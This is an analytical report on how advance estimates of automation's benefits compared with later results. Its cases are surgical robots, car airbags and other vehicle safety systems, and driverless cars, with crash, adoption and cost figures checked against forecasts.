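# How advance estimates of the social benefits of automation have compared with results

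## How an advance estimate of benefits is built and checked

Automation means having machines or software do work that people used to do, or help them do it. Before a new kind of automation is in wide use, companies, consultants, government agencies and academics often publish advance estimates of its benefits, such as deaths prevented or hours or dollars saved. Regulators weigh these estimates when deciding whether to require a device, and hospitals and investors weigh them when deciding whether to pay for one. Checking an estimate years later is hard because the benefit is the difference between what happened with the technology and what would have happened without it, and only the first can be measured.

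### The formula

Nearly all of these estimates come down to one multiplication:

benefit = N × r × g × v − costs

- N is the scope, the number of cases in which the technology could help, such as crashes, patients or pupils.
- r is the reach, the share of those cases in which the technology is in use by a given date.
- g is the gain per use, the average improvement each time someone uses the technology, compared with what would have happened without it.
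- v is the unit value, the money value of one unit of gain, such as an hour saved or a death prevented. An estimate in lives or hours leaves it out.

The comparison in g needs a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the technology, including improvements from other causes. If better anaesthesia would have reduced deaths after surgery anyway, that reduction is part of the baseline and doesn't count as a benefit of a new machine.

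Because the terms are multiplied together, modest errors compound. If scope, reach and gain per use each turn out to be 70% of the assumed value, the benefit before costs is 34% of the estimate. If the gain per use is zero, the benefit is also zero, however many people bought the technology.

### An estimate for surgical robots

In 2013 the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company published figures for twelve technologies in the year 2025. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Disruptive technologies* covered driverless vehicles, robotic limbs and exoskeletons, and also surgical robots, which are machines that hold instruments inside the patient while a surgeon steers them from a console. The calculation for surgical robots is short enough to follow in full:

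1. Surgeons perform 200 million major operations a year (N).
2. By 2025 they use robots in 5 to 15% of them (r), which makes 10 to 30 million operations.
3. About 3% of patients die after major surgery, so without robots 300,000 to 900,000 of these patients would die.
4. Robots prevent 20% of those deaths, which saves 60,000 to 180,000 lives a year.

The gain is therefore six deaths prevented per 1,000 operations (3% × 20%). McKinsey also credited robots with halving time in hospital.

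McKinsey varied only the robots' reach and kept the 3% and 20% figures fixed. The published range therefore reflects uncertainty about uptake, but not about whether the robots would save anyone.

### Potential, conditional forecast, forecast, target

McKinsey's figure of 60,000 lives that surgical robots could save is an estimate of potential benefit, meaning what a technology would yield if people adopted it widely and used it well. Because it assumes wide adoption, low sales can't refute it. McKinsey noted that its figures were "not risk- or probability-adjusted", so they make no allowance for the chance that hospitals wouldn't buy the machines or that the machines wouldn't work as hoped. The McKinsey Global Institute likewise calls its total for all twelve technologies, $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year, "neither predictive nor comprehensive".

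A conditional forecast is an estimate of what will happen if a stated condition is met. Nepogodiev, Picciochi and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical health policy 2025–35*, calculated that scaling up essential cancer surgery in low- and middle-income countries could return more than 80 billion international dollars (a unit that adjusts for local prices) a year. That estimate can't be tested unless someone funds the expansion.

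A plain forecast can be checked against the result once the period it covers has passed. Toh (2016) reported a survey by the bank RBC Capital Markets in which US surgeons expected robots to take part in about 35% of operations within five years, up from 15%. Intuitive (2026), the maker of the da Vinci robot, expected the number of da Vinci operations to grow by 13 to 15% during 2026, and in April it reported growth of about 16% for the first quarter.

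Targets express what somebody wants. In 2015 the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery, an expert group convened by the medical journal, set a target for every country to provide at least 5,000 operations per 100,000 people a year by 2030. Nepogodiev and colleagues found that, as of 2025, no low-income or lower-middle-income country had reached it. This shortfall is very little evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting, because the commission never said the countries would reach the target on their present course.

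An estimate of potential with a year attached is easily mistaken for a forecast when it is repeated without its footnote. McKinsey's figure for surgical robots somewhat mixes the two. A pure estimate of potential would assume robots in every operation that suits them, whereas 5 to 15% by 2025 is a judgement about how widely they could plausibly be used by then, which can turn out wrong. It seems fairest to test each term separately rather than score McKinsey as if it had predicted the total.

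### Checking the terms against 2025

A fair check compares the estimate with a result for the same date and population. A benefit that arrives in 2035 doesn't confirm an estimate for 2025, and robots in countries the estimate didn't cover don't count towards it. If the estimate depended on conditions, the checker also has to establish whether they were met. If they weren't, the result doesn't show whether the conditional claim was right. Finally, the checker subtracts the baseline, which is what would have happened without the technology, and divides the remaining benefit by the predicted one to get the share realised.

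Scope holds up best. *Size and distribution of the global volume of surgery in 2012* (Weiser, Haynes and colleagues, 2016) estimates that there were 312.9 million operations worldwide, 187.0 million of them in the 44 countries that spend most on health. McKinsey's 200 million is close to the second number. But the count is uncertain. Only 66 of the 194 member states of the World Health Organization had data, and Weiser and colleagues estimated the rest from each country's health spending, with an interval of 266 to 360 million around the total. Nepogodiev and colleagues give 266 million for 2019, and the 15% difference is much more likely to come from the methods than from a fall in surgery. Even for the United States, the numbers depend heavily on what counts as an operation. Weiser's team used 36.5 million a year, while *Mortality attributed to complications of surgical operations in the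 United States* cites one figure above 92 million and another, from national databases, of under 11 million.

Reach fell well short of McKinsey's estimate. Intuitive counted about 3,153,000 da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025. That is 1.6% of 200 million major operations, compared with the 5 to 15% McKinsey estimated, so reach was between 11% and 32% of the estimate. Other manufacturers also sell surgical robots, which raises the true number. But their robots would have had to perform more than twice as many operations as the da Vinci machines to bring the total to 10 million, the low end of McKinsey's range. Counting only comparable operations would lower the number, because the da Vinci total covers the whole world and includes fairly simple procedures, such as hernia repairs, that may not count as "major" operations.

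The shortfall may be mostly a matter of timing. Da Vinci operations grew by 18% in 2025, and at that pace they would pass 10 million in 2032, seven years later than in McKinsey's low case. That would be a smaller error than if the technology never spread, but the difference would matter little to a hospital that had budgeted for 2025.

The surgeons' forecast of 35% cannot be checked without knowing which kinds of operation it covers. The survey's starting point for 2016 was 15%. Applied to 36.5 million American operations, that is about 5.5 million, more than the number performed with da Vinci machines worldwide in 2025. The surgeons were presumably thinking of the kinds of operation they do themselves.

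### The death rate

The gain per use depends equally on two separate assumptions, the 3% death rate and the 20% cut. Published death rates for surgical patients vary about tenfold. *Non-Cardiac Surgery in Developing Countries* gives 0.4 to 0.8% for developed countries. *Mortality attributed to complications of surgical operations in the United States* cites rates of up to 2.1% within 30 days for patients admitted to hospital. *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery* describes a one-week study of 46,539 patients in 28 European countries, 4% of whom died before leaving hospital. The 3.5 million deaths a year that Nepogodiev's group attribute to the month after surgery equal about 1.3% of their 266 million operations.

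Much of the spread probably comes from differences in which patients are counted. Patients who go home the same day rarely die, so leaving them out raises the death rate. A rate of 3% is therefore defensible for some group of patients. But McKinsey multiplied it by 200 million operations, which looks like a count of nearly all surgery in rich countries, and a rate for sicker patients is too high for surgical patients as a whole.

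*Laparoscopic versus robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery* (Kawka, Fong and Gall, 2023) reviewed 45 randomised trials, none of which used a robot in an emergency. Emergency patients are among the most likely to die. If surgeons use robots only for planned operations, the robots' patients have a lower risk of death to begin with, and an estimate based on the death rate for all surgery would overstate how many deaths the robots could prevent.

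### Whether robots prevent deaths

None of the trials that Kawka and colleagues reviewed found a significant difference in deaths between robotic surgery and laparoscopy, the older keyhole technique in which the surgeon holds the instruments directly. A separate review, *The Evidence Behind Robot-Assisted Abdominopelvic Surgery* (2021), covered 50 trials with 4,898 patients. MedTech Dive reported that it found "no clear advantage with existing robotic platforms".

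The trials also can't show that the true figure is 0% rather than 20%. *Robot-assisted laparoscopic surgery versus conventional laparoscopic surgery in randomized controlled trials* (Roh, Nam and Kim, 2018) covers 27 trial reports with an average of 65 patients each. At a death rate of 3%, a trial of that size would have about two deaths in total, too few to detect a cut of one fifth. By the usual formula, a trial needs roughly 11,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2.4%. The total of 23,000 is three times the number of patients in all of Kawka's trials together. At a death rate of 0.6%, the requirement is nearer 60,000 per group. No one has run such a trial for surgical robots, and funding for one seems unlikely.

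Large registries include enough patients but lack random assignment. In an American registry of bowel surgery, *Disparities in robot utilization in colorectal surgery* found 28% lower odds of death within 30 days after robotic operations, with an interval from 9% to 43%. McKinsey's 20% falls well within that interval. But surgeons choose which patients get the robot, and statistical adjustment removes only recorded differences between patients. The comparison group also combines laparoscopy with open surgery, in which the surgeon makes one large cut.

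That mixing matters because the gain depends on what the robot replaces. The McKinsey Global Institute presented surgical robots as a way to make operations less invasive than open surgery. Laparoscopy already does this, and by 2025 it was the real alternative in many operations. For this reason, Tan, Ashrafian and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic surgery*, compared robots with open surgery and with laparoscopy separately across 108 studies. For liver cancer, *Robotic versus laparoscopic versus open hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma* reports about half the odds of complications with robots as with open surgery, but no significant difference from laparoscopy. For deaths within 90 days, the interval for robots compared with open surgery runs from 85% lower odds to 22% higher.

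Time in hospital follows the same pattern, and the data are much better. French national records in *Robotic surgery in France* show an average stay of 4.2 days after robotic operations, 5.7 after laparoscopy and 7.9 after open surgery. The robotic stay is 47% shorter than the stay for open surgery, close to McKinsey's figure of half, and 26% shorter than the stay for laparoscopy. Some of the 26% must reflect healthier patients, since 27 of the 32 randomised trials that reported length of stay found no significant difference. The trials still slightly favour the robot. The other five all found shorter stays with it, and on complications four trials favoured the robot, 31 found no significant difference and none favoured laparoscopy. This slight advantage may not be reliable, because Kawka and colleagues rated only seven of the 45 trials at low risk of bias.

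Perhaps more capable robots would cut deaths by the 20% McKinsey estimated. It was writing about robots with enhanced "senses, dexterity, and intelligence", which hospitals mostly did not have in 2025. Scimex's *Are robots in surgery better than regular ol' hands?* calls "robot" a misnomer for the current platforms because they lack any automation, and Bank of America Institute's *Paging Dr. Robot* (2025) puts most surgical robots at Level 1 autonomy, with a human overseeing them. Even if McKinsey was right about the gain per use, it was wrong about when hospitals would have such robots.

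### Costs, and what remains of the total

The last step in the formula is to subtract costs. Of the 13 trials that reported total cost, 11 found the robot significantly more expensive. Kawka and colleagues cite an extra $1,000 to $4,000 per operation. If robots did prevent six deaths per 1,000 operations, a 20% cut from a death rate of 3%, each death prevented would cost $170,000 to $670,000. With a death rate of 0.4%, the same 20% cut would cost $1.25 million to $5 million per death prevented, and whether the robots are worth having would then depend on the unit value.

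No one has measured how many lives were saved in 2025. The best anyone can do is repeat McKinsey's multiplication with better figures.

| Terms | Robotic operations | Death rate | Cut in deaths | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2013 | 10–30 million | 3% | 20% | 60,000–180,000 |
| With the da Vinci count for 2025 | 3.15 million | 3% | 20% | about 19,000 |
| With the lowest and highest death rates above | 3.15 million | 0.4–4% | 20% | about 2,500–25,000 |
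| If robots do not affect deaths | 3.15 million | any | 0% | 0 |

Better hospital records would narrow the range of death rates. *Perioperative mortality in low-, middle-, and high-income countries* sets out an agreed definition (deaths from any cause before discharge, up to 30 days, among everyone who had an anaesthetic in an operating theatre). But Nepogodiev and colleagues could find national figures for only 62 countries, and definitions varied between studies. Even complete records wouldn't show whether the 20% is right, because they would show how many patients died after robotic surgery but not how many of them would have died if a surgeon had operated with hand-held instruments.

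## How well a device works in use, and the case of automatic car-safety systems

Cars offer a far better test of gain per use than surgical robots do. The United States has recorded every fatal road crash since 1975, and manufacturers fitted new safety devices to some models years before others. Analysts can therefore compare millions of cars that have a device with similar cars that lack it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, began evaluating its own rules in 1975. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports that by 2014 the agency had evaluated nearly every life-saving technology introduced in cars and light trucks between about 1960 and 2010.

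The airbag is a well-documented case. It protects occupants without any action on their part, whereas an ordinary seat belt works only if they fasten it. In the early 1980s, about seven in eight Americans in front seats did not wear one.

### Estimating the gain before deployment

To forecast the benefit of airbags, NHTSA had to know what share of front-seat deaths they would prevent. Its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) drew on crash tests, a small fleet of early airbag cars and expert judgement.

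In crash tests, dummies protected by airbags generally scored 400 to 500 on a head-injury scale, well below the legal limit of 1,000. But in these tests the car hits a barrier squarely and the cabin stays intact. In 31% of deaths in real frontal crashes at speeds an airbag could handle, the victim's seating space had been crushed.

The early fleet was too small to show reliably whether airbags reduced deaths. General Motors had sold about 10,000 large cars with airbags in the 1974–76 model years, and by the end of 1983 ten people had died in their front seats. That is 0.119 deaths per thousand cars a year, the same rate as in similar cars without airbags, which implies no benefit. The 90% interval ran from a 70% increase in deaths to a 46% reduction. Two fewer deaths would have raised the estimated benefit from zero to 20%. In 1979, when the agency knew of only five deaths, it had estimated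 the benefit at 41%.

NHTSA therefore had to rely on judgement. An analyst at the agency reviewed the records of 781 unbelted people who had died in front seats and judged, case by case, whether an airbag would have saved them. The analyst concluded that it would have saved 192, or 25%. As a check, the analyst applied the same procedure to lap-and-shoulder belts and got 51%, close to the 40 to 50% that crash statistics suggested. Two other in-house studies of airbags gave estimates of 22.5 to 27.8% and 31.5 to 42%. NHTSA settled on 20 to 40% for airbags.

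In *Airbag benefits, airbag costs*, Evans (2004) identifies a bias in an earlier General Motors study in which four engineers reviewed 706 deaths. Because they reviewed only deaths, the engineers could identify people an airbag might have saved, but not people who survived without an airbag and would have died with one. Despite this bias, their estimate of 18%, published in 1973, was closer to the eventual result than most of the agency's estimates.

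### The forecasts in lives

In 1974 NHTSA calculated that airbags would save 12,000 lives a year. William Coleman, Transportation Secretary under President Ford, later put the saving at "over twelve thousand lives annually", according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a 1982 background paper for Congress. His figure presumably came from the agency's. But seat belts were already saving 3,000 people a year, so only 9,000 of the 12,000 would be new.

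NHTSA kept its estimate of 9,000 lives saved for longer than it should have. Road deaths fell sharply after the 1974 energy crisis and the 55 mph speed limit, so there were fewer people an airbag could save. Over the same period, NHTSA raised its estimate of the airbag's effectiveness from 32% to 40%, and the total stayed at 9,000. Its reasons included good results from seat belts and from newer airbags in tests, but the field data were too limited to support either percentage. By 1982, other estimates ranged from 6,000 to 9,000.

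The 1984 analysis set out its assumptions in more detail:

1. About 24,560 people would die in the front seats of cars in 1990 (N).
2. Every car would have airbags (r), about 2% of them out of order at any time.
3. Airbags would prevent 20 to 40% of deaths among unbelted people. Belts alone would prevent 40 to 50%, and belts with airbags 45 to 55% (g).
4. Belt use would stay at 12.5%.

The result was 4,570 to 9,110 lives a year, on top of those that belts already saved.

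### What the crash records showed

In *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags*, Kahane (1996) had records of 7,933 drivers who died in cars with airbags, and made two comparisons. The first used the millions of vehicles that had an airbag for the driver but none for the front passenger. If airbags work, the ratio of driver deaths to front-passenger deaths should be lower in those vehicles than in cars with no airbags. Airbags mainly help in frontal crashes, so Kahane also compared the ratio of frontal-crash deaths to other deaths in cars with airbags and in similar cars without them. Both methods largely cancel out differences in how much people drive.

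The average of the two was an 11% reduction in drivers' risk of death, with an interval of 7 to 15%. Agency analyses in 1992 and 1994 had found reductions of 11% and 10%, and Evans lists later estimates of 12% and 8%. The reduction was about 30% in purely frontal crashes, which most resemble the tests, but much smaller when the car was struck at an angle or rolled over afterwards.

In 1984, NHTSA overestimated how much airbags would protect unbelted drivers. Kahane estimated that airbags cut these drivers' risk by 13%, between a third and two thirds of what NHTSA had assumed. The forecast for belted drivers was about right. NHTSA expected airbags to raise protection from 40–50% with a belt alone to 45–55%, which means cutting the remaining risk by 8 to 10%, and the measured figure was 9%.

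Field investigations also found deaths caused by airbags, which case reviews could not have found. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a proposal to make airbags inflate less forcefully, estimated that they had saved 1,664 people by November 1996 and killed 52, of whom 32 were children. Most of the children were infants in rear-facing seats or unrestrained older children, who were too close to the airbag when it inflated. The 1982 paper for Congress had mentioned fears about children but concluded that such problems were not significant. The agency expected airbags to kill 128 children a year if every car and light truck had passenger airbags of that design and people's habits did not change.

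The same proposal cut the forecast to slightly more than 3,000 lives saved a year for a fully equipped fleet. Recent counts are close to that. NHTSA's figure for 2017 is about 2,800, or 31 to 61% of the 1984 forecast, even though the count includes light trucks and the forecast covered only cars. Analysts use the number of people who died and the device's measured effectiveness to calculate how many more would have died without it, so an error in the effectiveness figure makes the count wrong too.

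### Why the 1984 forecast was too high

Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, re-examined the 1984 analysis to find which inputs were wrong. The original model stopped giving valid results when they entered values for 1997, so they put the 1984 inputs into a newer cost-effectiveness model. They identified three main errors: NHTSA had overestimated the airbag's effectiveness, overestimated the baseline rates of death and injury, and underestimated seat belt use.

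The second error was visible early, because front-seat deaths had already fallen from about 26,000 in 1978 to 20,400 in 1983, according to NHTSA's own figures. They would have had to rise by a fifth from the 1983 level to reach the 24,560 forecast for 1990.

Belt use went from 12.5% to about 68% by 1996. To see what that does to an airbag's benefit, take 1,000 people in crashes that would kill all of them if they had neither belt nor airbag, and let u be the share wearing belts. Belts prevent 45% of the deaths among their wearers. Airbags then prevent 13% of the deaths among the unbelted and 9% of those that remain among the belted:

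lives saved by airbags = 1,000 × [0.13 × (1 − u) + 0.09 × 0.55 × u]

The table gives the result for three levels of belt use. It also shows the result if airbags prevented 30% of deaths among the unbelted, the middle of the range assumed in 1984.

| Belt use | Lives saved per 1,000, gain assumed in 1984 | Lives saved per 1,000, measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (drivers, 1983) | 265 | 119 |
| 68% (1996) | 130 | 75 |
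| 86% (2012) | 85 | 61 |

The rise in belt use to 68% would have halved the airbag's benefit even if the assumed gain had been correct. Replacing the assumed gain with the measured one reduces the benefit further, to 28% of the original figure.

This somewhat exaggerates the effect of belts because it doesn't account for lower belt use among people in deadly crashes. In one set of crash records that NHTSA used, belt use was 9.5% in the mildest crashes and 3.2% in the most severe. That helps explain why the agency still expected, in 1996, that more than two thirds of the people saved by airbags would be unbelted.

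The error in the belt assumption is partly excusable, because the 1984 analysis acknowledged that higher belt use would reduce the benefit, and the rule itself encouraged belt laws. Manufacturers would be exempt from the requirement for automatic protection if states with two thirds of the population passed such laws. Kahane credits the rule with breaking the "logjam" on belt laws, and belt use tripled between 1984 and 1987. Belts therefore saved some of the lives that the forecast had credited to airbags, partly because of the same regulation.

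### Antilock brakes and stability control

Antilock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They did this reliably on test tracks and usually shortened stops on wet roads, which led engineers to expect fewer serious crashes. NHTSA's long-term evaluation, published in 2009, found almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Drivers with antilock brakes hit fewer pedestrians and, on wet roads, fewer other vehicles, but they ran off the road more often. Non-fatal crashes fell by about 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks.

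No one has fully explained the extra crashes in which cars leave the road. Drivers may steer too sharply in a panic, which matters more when the wheels still respond to steering. Track tests are unlikely to reveal this because the driver knows what is about to happen.

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Its forecast was based on better evidence, because by 2007, when NHTSA issued the requirement, enough cars already had the system for the agency to use crash records. The agency expected stability control to prevent 71% of rollovers in cars and 84% in sport utility vehicles. A 2014 update estimated that it reduced fatal rollovers by about 60% in cars and 74% in light trucks. The categories differ slightly, but the forecast of the gain per use seems to have been much more accurate than the one for airbags.

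The forecast of lives saved is harder to judge. NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every car and light truck had it. It counted just under 2,000 lives saved in 2015, but many vehicles on the road that year had been built before the requirement took effect.

### Tyre-pressure monitoring

Tyre-pressure monitors warn a driver when a tyre is badly under-inflated. Congress ordered them in 2000 after a series of fatal tyre failures, most notoriously on Ford Explorers. In 2005 NHTSA forecast that they would save 161 "equivalent lives" a year, a unit that counts injuries as fractions of a death. The agency also expected the costs to exceed the benefits.

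Mulholland (2025), in *Don't TREAD on Anyone?*, compared deaths in each car model before and after it gained a tyre-pressure monitor, and found about 11 fewer deaths a year from tyre failure. Deaths that police attributed to wrong tyre pressure did not change measurably. The system cost about $125 per car, compared with the $66 NHTSA had expected.

The figure of 11 is probably too low for the whole benefit. It leaves out injuries, and a soft tyre can cause a skid or lengthen a stop without anyone recording a tyre failure. Mulholland also finds 56 fewer deaths over a car's first five years and divides by five, but then inconsistently compares this yearly average with the full cost of a year's new cars. Counting all 56 deaths, at the $3.5 million per life that NHTSA used, gives a benefit of about $196 million, still far below the cost of at least $1.8 billion after savings on fuel and tyre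 wear.

Counting deaths from all causes gives a very different estimate, 663 fewer deaths a year. But manufacturers often added monitors when they redesigned a model, so the redesign may explain some of that drop. The Explorer, for example, got its monitor in 2002 along with a lower body, a longer wheelbase and a new suspension, all of which make a rollover less likely. Mulholland therefore prefers the narrower count, by which the monitors are a net loss.

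### Falling short and still being worth the cost

A device can fall far short of its forecast benefits and still be worth buying, because the forecast benefits may have been much larger than its cost. Thompson and colleagues conclude that airbags were less cost-effective than the 1984 inputs implied, but still "a reasonable investment in safety".

Evans disagrees, and puts the benefits of driver airbags at $1.60 billion a year, less than half their cost. The driver airbags in use in 2003 had cost about $30 billion, or $3 billion a year over ten years, and replacing those that had inflated cost another $0.46 billion a year. For passenger airbags, the cost of replacement alone exceeded the benefits.

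Much of the disagreement comes from the value assigned to each death. Evans counts only economic losses, which come to just under $1 million per death, mostly from lost work. Many analysts add a value for the lost years of life themselves. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) covers US car-safety standards from 1968 to 2019. Adding this value raises its estimate of total benefits from $3.7 trillion to $17.3 trillion, against costs of just over $1 trillion.

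Applying the same ratio to Evans's figures gives only a rough estimate, because the ratio covers many technologies combined, but it changes the conclusion about one of the two airbags. The driver's airbag would produce benefits of about $7.5 billion a year at a cost of $3.5 billion. The passenger's would produce about $1.6 billion at a cost of $2.9 billion, mainly because the passenger seat is often empty.

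## How fast a technology spreads, and the case of autonomous vehicles

U.S. law came to require airbags in every new car, so forecasters could more or less assume they would become universal in new cars. No law requires anyone to buy or ride in an autonomous vehicle, a car or truck that drives itself. Forecasts of how much safer these vehicles would be have held up well so far, but forecasts of how much of the driving they would do by 2025 were more than a thousand times too high.

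### What forecasters expected

The easiest forecast to check against results is in the McKinsey Global Institute's 2013 report on disruptive technologies, which also contained the estimate for surgical robots. McKinsey assumed that 5 to 20% of all driving would be autonomous in 2025 and that autonomous vehicles would have 70 to 90% fewer accidents, and calculated that they could save 30,000 to 150,000 lives that year. Dividing the lives saved by the product of the two percentages shows that McKinsey started from about 850,000 deaths a year at either end of the range. The estimate must therefore cover the world, since fewer than 40,000 people a year die on American roads.

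Fagnant and Kockelman (2015), in *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated the benefits for the United States at three levels of adoption.

| Share of cars that are autonomous | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in crashes per autonomous car | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Lives saved a year | 1,100 | 9,600 | 21,700 |
| Hours of delay saved a year | 756 million | 1,680 million | 2,772 million |
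| Assumed extra price of the car | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Yearly saving per autonomous car, economic costs only | $2,110 | $2,160 | $2,910 |
| The same, with a value on suffering and loss of life | $3,120 | $4,580 | $6,680 |

Fagnant and Kockelman estimated that at 10% adoption, two thirds of the economic saving would come from lighter congestion, because a few smoothly driven cars in each lane would steady the traffic behind them. At 90%, most of it would come from fewer crashes. They did not say when adoption would reach these levels, but they noted that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had predicted in 2012 that Americans could experience autonomous cars within five years. If prices then took another five years to fall, they wrote, such cars "may be commonplace by 2022".

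Two McKinsey consultants, Bertoncello and Wee (2015), interviewed more than 30 experts for *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world*. They thought fully autonomous cars were unlikely to be on public roads by 2020–22. By mid-century, they wrote, driverless cars and driver-assistance systems together could reduce crashes by up to 90%. Users could gain as much as 50 minutes a day, and the United States could need 5.7 billion fewer square metres of parking. A chart in the same article drops the "up to" and shows crashes falling "by 90%". GeekWire, a technology news site, also dropped the hedging and wrote that the cars would make roads "not only safer, but just better".

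The RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how safe autonomous cars should be before companies may sell them. In one scenario in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of driving after 40 years and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. These estimates are conditional, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The model "does not predict the pace" of adoption, which the user has to supply. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, which was developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

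### Crashes per mile

The best data on gain per use come from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo calculates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, which makes its rate 82% lower. The reduction is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag inflated, and 95% for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

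Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, including ones too minor for most people to report to the police. It builds the human figure for injury crashes as follows:

1. It counts the passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It divides that count by the miles people drove on the same kinds of road.
3. It raises the result to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports.
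4. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most.

The allowance for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate by almost half. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower. That figure probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the airbag comparison has no such allowance and still shows a rate 82% lower.

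*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents that operators had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After they discarded the 78% of genuine crashes that they judged too minor, 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos remained, over about 50 million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, with an interval from 68% to 89%.

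Those injury figures rest on only 14 Waymo crashes, and seven more had injuries of unknown severity. If all seven are counted with the injury crashes, the reduction is still about 72%. For some kinds of crash, there were too few crashes to draw any conclusion. Waymos collided with three cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high.

The two methods' results differ most for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh's team found 76% fewer, and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting may explain the 35% figure. The choice of baseline probably matters too. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in the city at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh's team used 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, and they didn't weight it towards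 the busy streets where Waymo's taxis work or adjust it for unreported crashes.

Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. That seems a good answer. Having fewer people exposed to crashes is also a benefit, provided the empty trips don't add too much traffic.

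A more serious limit is that all of this evidence comes from one company, Waymo. General Motors' Cruise also ran driverless taxis until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh's team counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police but couldn't calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage for Cruise. No national rule requires companies that operate autonomous vehicles to publish their mileage, and most publish little or none. A company with a good record has more reason to publish, so Waymo's 82% may well be better than the average for the technology.

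Even so, McKinsey's 70 to 90% looks like a good forecast. Fagnant and Kockelman's 50% for the early years now looks too cautious.

### Human drivers as the baseline

Streetsblog USA called the human driver a "way too low" bar for autonomous vehicles. Human crash rates include crashes by people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to show how its cars change the present situation, which includes those drivers. It adds that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

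Waymo is largely right not to use a perfect driver as the baseline for estimating a benefit, since a perfect driver was not one of the alternatives. But the average driver may not be the right baseline either. Waymo describes its service as comparable to ride-hailing, so many of its passengers would otherwise have travelled with a paid driver, who is probably less likely to be drunk than the average driver. Waymo says there are no public figures for how often these paid drivers crash.

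Fagnant and Kockelman cite federal figures showing that alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue plays a part in more than 40% of fatal crashes. If the same is true of injury crashes, a rough adjustment is to remove 40% of them from the human record while leaving the miles unchanged. This lowers the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.3 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 70% lower than that.

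Waymo's safety advantage is also nearly as large when the comparison is with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

The early forecasts were mostly about lives saved, and nobody can yet measure the effect on deaths directly. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* gives a federal estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance. By the usual formula, Waymo would need roughly 2.4 billion miles for an 80% chance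 of detecting a halving of the death rate. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to measure the effect on deaths, and doesn't report them separately.

It offers two substitutes. One is the count of crashes with serious injury or death, which was about three, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The other is a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like General Motors' early review of airbag cases, the simulation covers only fatal crashes, so it can't count deaths that the software would cause. The count of serious crashes doesn't have this problem and is much better evidence.

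### Miles without a driver

No one has a complete count of driverless miles in the United States, so this comparison uses Waymo's total. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024 and 170.7 million by December 2025, the latter figure according to Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026). They therefore drove roughly 120 million miles in 2025. Americans drove 3,323.8 billion miles that year, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends*. Waymo's share was 0.0036%, or one mile in 27,500. The low end of McKinsey's range is almost 1,400 times that share.

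The share is growing quickly. EVMagz put Waymo's total at 96 million miles in June 2025, so Waymo drove about 175 million miles in the following year. That is 0.005% of the 3,336 billion miles that FRED's *Moving 12-Month Total Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026) gives for the year to April 2026, or one mile in 19,000.

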